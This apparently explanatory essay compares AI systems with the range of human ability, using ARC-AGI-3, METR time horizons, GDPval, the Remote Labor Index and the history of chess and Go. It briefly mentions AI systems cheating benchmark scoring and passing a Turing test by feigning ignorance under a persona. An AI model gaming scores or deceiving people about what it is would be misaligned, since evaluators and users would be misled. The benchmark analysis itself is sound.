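In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent in two tests on ARC-AGI-3. The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

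Memory affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and eventually its oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, still below the estimated 48 percent for people.

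The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. But people remember why they made their last move, and would probably also do worse if they forgot it each time and had only a notebook to rely on. The Provider Adapter harness is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, although the people had no notebook. In that harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

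Astra probably beat the average tester in either harness. Its score of 62.7 percent is above the average tester's 48 percent, and it came from private games that the designers made harder than the public ones. Based on these results, OpenAI's models passed the average tester between July and September 2026.

Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which overstated the improvement because the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

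Developers can also tailor a harness to particular games. Researchers at Duke University used a few of the public games to build one for Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses are a poor way to measure progress, because success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. This objection applies less to Astra's results, because OpenAI designed the memory features for general use.

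### Other video games

Long commercial games test whether a system can keep pursuing a goal over many hours. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen and beat *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. It completed the first stages of *Baba Is You*, where players change the rules by pushing words around.

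Many children finish Pokémon games, so earlier systems' failure to do so would be reasonable evidence of a weakness. Success is less informative because fans have written detailed guides to *Pokémon FireRed* since 2004, and a language model's training data probably includes many of them. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it came out after Sol's training cutoff. Sol won one of its randomised daily challenges, though knowledge of the first game probably helped.

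None of these results has a human baseline. Thousands of people have finished each game, but we don't know how many adults could do so if asked to play. To compare people and AI properly, researchers have to recruit players who haven't chosen the game themselves. For AI GameStore, a benchmark of simpler games, researchers recruited 106 such people from an online research panel. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected recordings of 64 people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3. The collection contains only successful games, so it can help explain how people learn the rules but can't be used to estimate how often they fail to learn them.

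### Everyday assistance and computer use

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of 466 questions that someone might ask an assistant. Answering them requires web searches, documents and several steps of reasoning. People answered 92 percent correctly, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 with plugins. Mialon and colleagues thought that general intelligence in a machine would depend on being as robust as an average person on such questions.

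Some of the questions are harder than "conceptually simple" suggests. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints one from the easiest level. It asks how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record marathon pace, using Wikipedia's figure for the Moon's closest distance from Earth. The test taker has to look up two figures, convert the marathon record into a speed, divide the distance by that speed, and round to the nearest thousand hours. About a quarter of adults in the OECD's survey are at or below Level 1 in numeracy, where problems have one or two steps. Many of them would probably get this question wrong.

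In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed scores of 64.8 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 62.8 percent for GPT-5 on GAIA's 165 public questions. Both were far below the human score of 92 percent, but the least able adults would probably also score far below 92, so these results don't show that either model was below them.

OSWorld tests whether a system can operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its 369 tasks involve everyday programs such as spreadsheets and email. At its release in 2024, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks and the best model about 12 percent.

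*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a much harder successor to OSWorld, with tasks that take an AI more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Most of the tasks require information from at least two programs or online services. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the median time a person needs is about 1.6 hours. Small errors matter far more over 250 steps, because a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake would finish 74 percent of 30-step tasks but only 8 percent of 250-step tasks.

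*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) distinguishes two scores that researchers report for OSWorld 2.0. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks that a system completes in full, while partial accuracy gives credit for the parts it gets right. For example, if a system has to find ten invoices, enter them in a spreadsheet and email the total to a manager, but misreads one invoice, it might earn most of the partial credit and no binary credit. A system that gets 90 percent of the parts right in every task could score 90 percent on partial accuracy and zero on binary accuracy.

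Only the binary score shows whether a person could leave the whole task to the system. People must be scored the same way in any comparison, since a person who misreads one invoice has also failed the task. OSWorld 2.0 is also a poor test of the lowest threshold, because its tasks are professional office work that many adults have never done. When OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer-use model, it is comparing Astra with other models, not with people.

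### Being taken for a person

Nearly every adult can hold a conversation. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine count as intelligent if a judge couldn't tell it from a person in a text conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran his test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each five-minute round, a judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person.

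| System | Share of games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but only when its instructions included a persona. The instructions told it to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, to write very short replies without full stops, and not to pretend to know much about the world.

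Jones and Bergen regard the persona as a legitimate part of the system, because language models are good at adapting to instructions. They also argue that stylistic tricks can't fully explain the result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. These arguments answer the charge of cheating well, but they don't show that GPT-4.5 was as capable as the people it beat.

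The judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model could improve its chances of passing as human by withholding information. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

People can also fail the test without lacking any human ability. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that in an earlier version, with only one partner per conversation, judges identified real people as human just 67 percent of the time. The result for GPT-4.5 is strong evidence that it can imitate a person for five minutes, but it doesn't show where the model falls relative to the range of human ability.

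### What remained weak in late 2026

The models of 2026 can learn a new game while they play it, but ARC-AGI-3 measures this learning only over a single game, which took people a median of about seven minutes. Astra kept what it had learned as notes and condensed reasoning, while the weights set during its training stayed the same. This is enough to beat the typical person in one sitting. Beating people at these games doesn't show that a system can improve over months in a job as people do, which would require it to decide what to keep and find it again among everything else it has encountered.

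Reliability also remains a problem. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* notes that a system can answer the same GAIA question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Small changes in settings can also have strange effects. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with no reasoning effort but 17.5 percent with low effort. A single high score shows what a system can do but not how often it fails, which anyone who depends on it needs to know. For everyday tasks, examiners should run each item many times and compare the failure rate with that of individual adults, who also make mistakes.

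Physical work is the clearest remaining gap, although robots are improving. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. At that rate, a robot has a 44 percent chance of sorting 20 parts in a row correctly. The report gives no figure for human workers on the same lines. Sorting parts in a factory is much more predictable than the things nearly every adult does at home, such as clearing a table or getting dressed.

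### Leaving out the body

Most tests of AI use only text or a screen, which favours machines because it leaves out many of the tasks that nearly every adult can do. The hypothetical woman who works in a hotel laundry can fold a sheet, catch a bus and carry a full cup across a room, but GAIA tests none of these abilities. They feel effortless but take a great deal of computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

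The argument for excluding physical tasks is that a physical limitation doesn't imply a mental one. A person paralysed from the neck down can't fold a sheet, but we don't think less of their intelligence. Likewise, if a chatbot fails at laundry only because it has no hands, that failure isn't evidence about whether it understands laundry.

Examiners could test whether a failure is due to the robot or the AI by having people operate the same robot. If most adults can fold a sheet by operating it from another room, the robot is good enough for the task, and an AI that fails with it lacks some skill in perception, planning or control. Most people have never worked a robot, so they would need time to practise, and the AI should have a similar amount.

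It is therefore reasonable to leave out perception and movement when a claim is explicitly limited to solving problems on a screen. Someone who says that AI has passed the least able adults in general has to include perception and movement, because many of those adults are best at physical and practical tasks.

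## Comparisons with people at work

Many jobs need only a computer, so an AI system can attempt them without a body. One participant in the 2025 debate suggested comparing AI with the worst professionals, or with those at the 10th percentile. This participant thought AI was probably already better than the least capable therapists and tutors, whose jobs involve few long independent projects.

The suggestion came without evidence, but it is plausible for tutoring, where a pupil brings a problem, the tutor explains it, and the session ends. To test it, researchers could compare the progress of pupils who use the system with the progress of each tutor's pupils separately, since an average over all tutors would not show how the weakest tenth perform. Therapy is a harder case because a therapist also has to remember what a client said last month and act if the client is in danger. A system could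 be good at the conversation but fail at both.

Few studies report how much performance varies among professionals. Martínez's re-analysis of the bar exam is an exception, and it put GPT-4's essays at about the 15th percentile of people who passed. By that measure, GPT-4 was past the 10th percentile of newly qualified lawyers in March 2023, though writing exam essays is not part of a lawyer's job.

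Another exception is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published in 2024. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and 18 percent of these failed to improve on the starting code. The best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. A system could therefore easily beat the weakest attempts, but its rank among the experts depended on the time allowed.

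METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. It suggested that here too, the problem was more often stringing many steps together than lacking the skills for single steps.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure this weakness. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

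1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the system cheated the scoring.
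3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the item's difficulty.

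For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *h* is at least 16 hours. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. If *h* is exactly 16 hours, *k* is 1, because 1 / (1 + 4/16) = 0.8. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes.

That last figure is a rough extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But simple jobs depend on this kind of reliability. A clerk who handles 200 ten-minute requests a week and fails 1% of them makes two mistakes.

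A model with a 50 percent success rate can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could learn which tasks to give it, as with a weak employee.

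### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. With the later ones, the series of 50% horizons is:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
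| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of estimate) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a new set of tasks |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model completes some tasks and fails others, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from five to 66 hours. The last models measured on those tasks may therefore be much closer together, or much further apart, than they appear in the table.

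The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026).

METR extended its tests again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Information made the figure for Astra public, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites its report. The figure is less certain than the earlier ones because it is second-hand and because METR had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks.

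The November tests also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are weaknesses, but designing evaluations is specialist work, and many competent programmers might fail at it too.

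The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent gain between GPT-4 and o1 falls within the two-to-30-minute range.

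### Why a time horizon doesn't give a percentile

METR defines a task's length as the time taken by people who succeeded at it, so the length doesn't show how many people could succeed. If only one adult in 50 can fix a certain program, and those who can need ten minutes, METR gives it the same length as a ten-minute task that nearly every adult can do.

METR's participants are also far from the lower end of the adult range. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This seriously limits the precision of the horizons, but even a larger sample of programmers wouldn't let us convert them into percentiles of adults.

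The hypothetical woman in the hotel laundry would fail almost every programming task in METR's set, including the ten-minute ones, so even GPT-4 ranks above her on METR's scale. But she has kept her job for years, and GPT-4 can't match her at it.

Her job would not count as a long task in any case, because METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, folding linen or answering customers' emails for a year is a short task repeated thousands of times. A time horizon doesn't directly measure what makes such work difficult, which is doing it reliably, noticing when something is different, and coming back the next day.

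Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined benchmarks in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A system with a horizon of a week in programming might therefore have a horizon of minutes in another desk job.

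### Tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own employees' work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates how often agents (AI systems that carry out a task by themselves) completed research tasks:

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

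Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 35 percent at launching it and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week for Astra on METR's tasks. Part of this gap comes from the people whose completion times set the task lengths. METR's participants are new to each project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's participants, in which case a 40-hour task on METR's scale could be a four-hour task at OpenAI.

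Naam finds a larger gap at the 80% level. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and calculates that predictions based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those predictions come from a general index of AI capability rather than from measured horizons, so the exact ratios mean little.

The 80% figure is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could complete as written. An agent with a true 50% horizon of four hours and a curve with *k* equal to 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of the requests are impossible, its success rate cannot exceed 85%, and its measured 80% horizon drops to 15 minutes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and says his overall conclusions hold despite the uncertainty.

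These figures don't include the success rate of the company's weakest researchers on the same tasks. If those researchers also finish fewer than half of their four-hour tasks without help, the agents have already passed them.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare AI's finished work with that of professionals. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compared a person's result with a model's, without knowing which was which.

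In the first results, published in September 2025 and based on 220 of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-5 reached 38.8 percent and the older GPT-4o about 12 percent. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2.

These rates can be used to estimate roughly whether each model was above the 10th percentile of professionals. If better professionals always produced better work, someone at the 10th percentile would beat a randomly chosen colleague 10 percent of the time. But the quality of anyone's work varies from task to task. If that variation is as large as the differences between professionals, they would win about 23 percent of the time. On that assumption, GPT-4o was below the 10th percentile, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were above it. AI would then have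 passed the weakest tenth of these professionals on GDPval's tasks between May 2024 and August 2025.

The estimate is an average over 44 occupations, so it doesn't apply to each of them. Expert judgments are also inconsistent, since two experts judging the same comparison agreed only about 71 percent of the time. The experienced professionals OpenAI selected are a demanding comparison group, though, so a system at their 10th percentile has probably passed more than a tenth of everyone in the occupation.

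The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

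The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The best score was still below 4 percent at the end of the year. Many of the failed attempts were incomplete, of poor quality or in files that didn't open properly.

The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven hours for a typical GDPval task. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, but many of these projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which AI systems had been trained on far less than text.

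The size of a project matters especially when a client has to accept all of it. If a project has ten parts, and a system does each part acceptably 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will do all ten acceptably in only 2.8 percent of projects. The same system could look close to a professional when experts judge one part at a time.

But the low score doesn't mean that AI is less capable than the weakest freelancer. The index includes only projects that a freelancer finished, so people score 100 percent by design, much as they did on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Freelancers who missed the deadline or lost the client don't appear. No single freelancer could do every project in the index, either. A weak animator might complete several of the animation projects but none of the architecture ones.

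These results are also too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. OpenAI has since moved to an internal second version of its GDPval test, which the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists among the company's charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Scores on this version may not be comparable with those from 2025.

### Parts of a job outside the tests

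In all these measures, a person has already decided what the system should do. METR's tasks have precise instructions, GDPval supplies a written request, and the Remote Labor Index a brief. Even OpenAI's figures on its own research cover tasks that a researcher has handed over. As Lee points out, workers don't always know what needs doing, and the goal can change during a project. A mediocre receptionist sees that a visitor has been waiting for half an hour and goes to find out why without being told to.

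OpenAI tested a small part of this in 2025 by shortening some of GDPval's requests, so that GPT-5 had to work out more of the context, and it did worse. GPT-6.2 Astra still had this problem a year later, according to thezvi, who describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's summary of users' reactions, not a measurement, and it doesn't compare Astra with a weak employee, who may also misunderstand the boss.

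Learning about a workplace is missing from these tests for a different reason. METR deliberately makes its tasks self-contained, so that people and AI start with equal knowledge. This is fair, but it means that AI is always compared with someone on their first day. After a year, even the least capable employee usually knows which customers pay late, where the old files are and whom to ask about a broken printer. GDPval doesn't test this knowledge because its requests come with the necessary files. The Remote Labor Index is closer to real conditions for freelancers, who often start without such knowledge. But its projects are separate, so a system can't benefit from having worked for the same client before.

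Mistakes have much milder consequences in a test than at work. As Witkin notes, METR's researchers acknowledge that very few of their tasks penalize a single error. An AI that deletes a customer's records in a test loses one point, the same as if it had done nothing. GDPval's experts could prefer the model's work in nine comparisons out of ten even if its work in the tenth contained an error that would end a person's career.

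It is debatable whether accountability for errors belongs in a comparison of ability. An accountant can lose a licence and a chatbot can't, but this difference comes from law and contracts and doesn't make the accountant more intelligent. Other parts of accountability do depend on ability, such as checking one's own work, admitting a mistake before it spreads and putting it right. Examiners could test these by planting an error in a system's earlier work and recording whether it notices the error, reports it and repairs the damage, then doing the same with people who hold the job.

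## How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's diagram left open how quickly AI would get from the bottom of the human range to the top. The longest records come from programs built for a single task. AI Impacts (2020) estimated how many years such programs took to get from beginner level to the level of the best people, or close to it. The last column shows how long this took if we use other dates the evidence allows.

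| Task | Start | End | AI Impacts' estimate | With other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | 40 to 56 years |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | Up to 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years | 32 to 51 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years | Unknown for the very best player |
| ImageNet (naming what a photograph shows) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | 1 to 6 years |

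### Choosing the start and end dates

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner has about 800 points and an average player about 1500, enough to score 98 percent against the beginner. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from 1957, using a program that a graph by Hans Moravec puts at about 800. Moravec gives no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

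The count ends in 2006, when the chess program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Ending the count with Deep Blue would give 40 years, while starting it in 1950 and still ending with Rybka would give 56.

Chess programs rose from 800 to 2902 Elo points in 49 years, a gain of about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had 3558 points, a gain of about 47 a year since Rybka. Based on these rough figures, programs seem to have moved through the human range about as fast as they later moved beyond it. The crossing took decades because the range is wide in Elo points, not because progress stalled.

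The date when Go programs reached beginner level is less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses, from the developer of a successful Go program and a Go wiki, that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so crossing the human range took at most 49 years.

The end date is more certain. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, giving it odds of about 8 to 1. Suppose the May version would have won only 11 percent of its games against Ke, or odds of about 1 to 8. Multiplying the two odds, as the Elo system does, makes the October version Ke's equal. If the May version would have done any better, the October version was stronger than Ke.

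Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating a champion, but the crossing appears to take only six months if it is measured from professional level. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, once noted that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, yet AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the crossing from 1956 to 1994, but the evidence for both dates is weak. The start date is based on Arthur Samuel's television demonstration of a program in 1956, and on the fact that showing it to IBM's shareholders reportedly raised the share price. The start can't be later than 1962, because by then one of Samuel's programs had beaten a future state champion. The end date is based on a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion,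 Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws. Chinook was probably close to Tinsley's level, but it had not shown that it was better. In 2007, researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw from the opening position. Ending the count there gives 51 years instead of 38.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start of the crossing on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. The measured period ends with AlphaStar's victory over MaNa, who was about 13th in that year's professional circuit, so it doesn't cover the time needed to beat the best player. It also combines two games, because AlphaStar played the sequel.

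Unlike in the other tasks, AI crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet, but that range is based on very few people. The test allows five guesses at the subject of each photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had five volunteers take it, and they scored from 74 to 89 percent, with a median of 81. It sets the top of the range at 94.9 percent (a 5.1 percent error rate), the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories. AlexNet passed the median volunteer in 2012, and a Microsoft system passed the trained person in 2015.

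AlexNet made an unusually large jump, from roughly the weakest volunteer's level to above the median. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every other team up to 2012 got at least 25 percent of the images wrong, while AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong. If the human range started at the best volunteer's level, the crossing would have taken about a year.

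The name given to the trained person's score matters just as much. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls that 5.1 percent error rate average human performance and reserves "superhuman" for half that rate. Systems reached the lower rate in 2017, but only on ImageNet's photographs. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* argues that people still outperform such models in real use, partly because test designers have ignored how hard each image is for people.

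Other records cover only the upper part of the range. For limit Texas Hold 'Em poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years between a better-than-average program in 1997 and an unbeatable one in 2015. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* examines programs that detect eye damage in photographs. The first, in 1996, was already just below specialist level, and Google's matched eight specialists in 2016. Johnson estimates that the crossing took about ten years, but those dates are 20 years apart.

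None of these records starts with the least able adults. A chess beginner, for example, has learned the rules and chosen to play. The gap between beginner and champion reflects years of practice as well as differences in ability, so the durations are a better measure of the range of skill than of the range of intelligence.

### Explanations for slow crossings

Alexander wrote in 2017 that he had found Yudkowsky's argument for a fast crossing convincing. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might equal an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. But Grace's earlier data on chess and Go showed that AI took decades to cross the human range in those games. Alexander considered four explanations for the slow pace, all of which can now be compared with evidence from language models.

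Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations make people differ widely even though they share one brain design. Alexander objected that this explains why people differ, but not why the differences are so large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

Evidence from language models can't settle the matter, because if differences between humans aren't evidence of how hard it is to improve an AI, any crossing time is possible. But it suggests that similar designs can be years apart. One participant in the 2025 debate pointed out that GPT-5 and weaker models such as Meta's Llama 4 have broadly the same architecture, and compared the differences to Yudkowsky's "engine tweaks". Developers still needed years to find such tweaks.

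Another explanation is that the brain was not built for tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of the game's blocks. People may do arithmetic and chess in a similarly roundabout way, although their brains perform far harder calculations whenever they catch a ball. If so, the weakest chess players would be about as bad as possible, and the best would have found a way to use more of the brain's power.

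This fits MMLU, on which non-specialists did little better than guessing and AI took years to go from their level to expert level. If this is right, people should differ much less at tasks that suit the brain, but Alexander thought self-driving cars were a counterexample. Driving depends on recognising objects and moving among them, yet in 2017 he had the impression that the cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best drivers.

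The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are better evidence against this explanation. They require only basic concepts, but some online workers solved every puzzle they tried and others solved none. Some of the workers who solved none may have given up.

Alexander next suggested that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and very poor at others, so their average falls within the human range. A self-driving car has quick reflexes and never gets lost, but may not cope with ice or an animal on the road. He still found it surprising that such different abilities so often average out to a human level.

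Selection explains some of this. A commenter on Slate Star Codex replied that people hold contests with machines only where both sides have a chance. Adding up scores from different parts of a test explains more. Suppose a test has two halves, and on each half the least able adult scores zero and the best gets full marks. A system goes from zero to full marks on one half during 2020 and on the other during 2030. Its total score enters the human range in 2020, stays at half marks from 2021 to 2029, and reaches the top at the end of 2030. The system took one year to cross the human range on each half, but eleven years to cross it on the whole test.

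The delay comes from the floor and ceiling on scores. If a steadily improving system could keep earning points for superhuman work and losing them for subhuman work, its total score would also cross the human range in one year.

Games without a maximum score can produce a similar delay. In a forum discussion about GPT-4, a chess enthusiast argued that a weak program wins games because of its best skill, while a strong one loses them because of its worst. Chess programs could spot short tactical sequences better than any human long before they could beat the best players overall. Of Alexander's explanations, uneven ability fits language models best, since the same model can score far above most people on verbal tests and far below them on visual ones.

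The remaining possibility is that the human range really is wide. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached chimpanzee level in five years would gain four points a year. At that rate, it would pass the "village idiot" after 12.5 years and Einstein after 50, spending three-quarters of those 50 years in the human range.

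His evidence for these proportions is thin. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The human range therefore spans 450 cubic centimetres, a little less than the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. But brain volume is only a weak guide to intelligence.

A measure of brain size that adjusts for body size gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured as a difference (5 against 2), but smaller when measured as a ratio (3 times against 5 times). As with Yudkowsky's line, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

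Alexander points out that a wide human range would be reassuring, because AI would need a long time to cross it, but also worrying, because evolution must have produced it quickly. That speed suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. Language models partly fit this comparison. GPT-3 scored well above chance on MMLU while its smaller versions did not, but later gains also came from new methods, such as training models to reason before answering.

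### Yudkowsky's 2025 statement

In 2025, an X user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the "village idiot" and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he said that crossing that distance had taken "less than 7%" of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached village idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on this.

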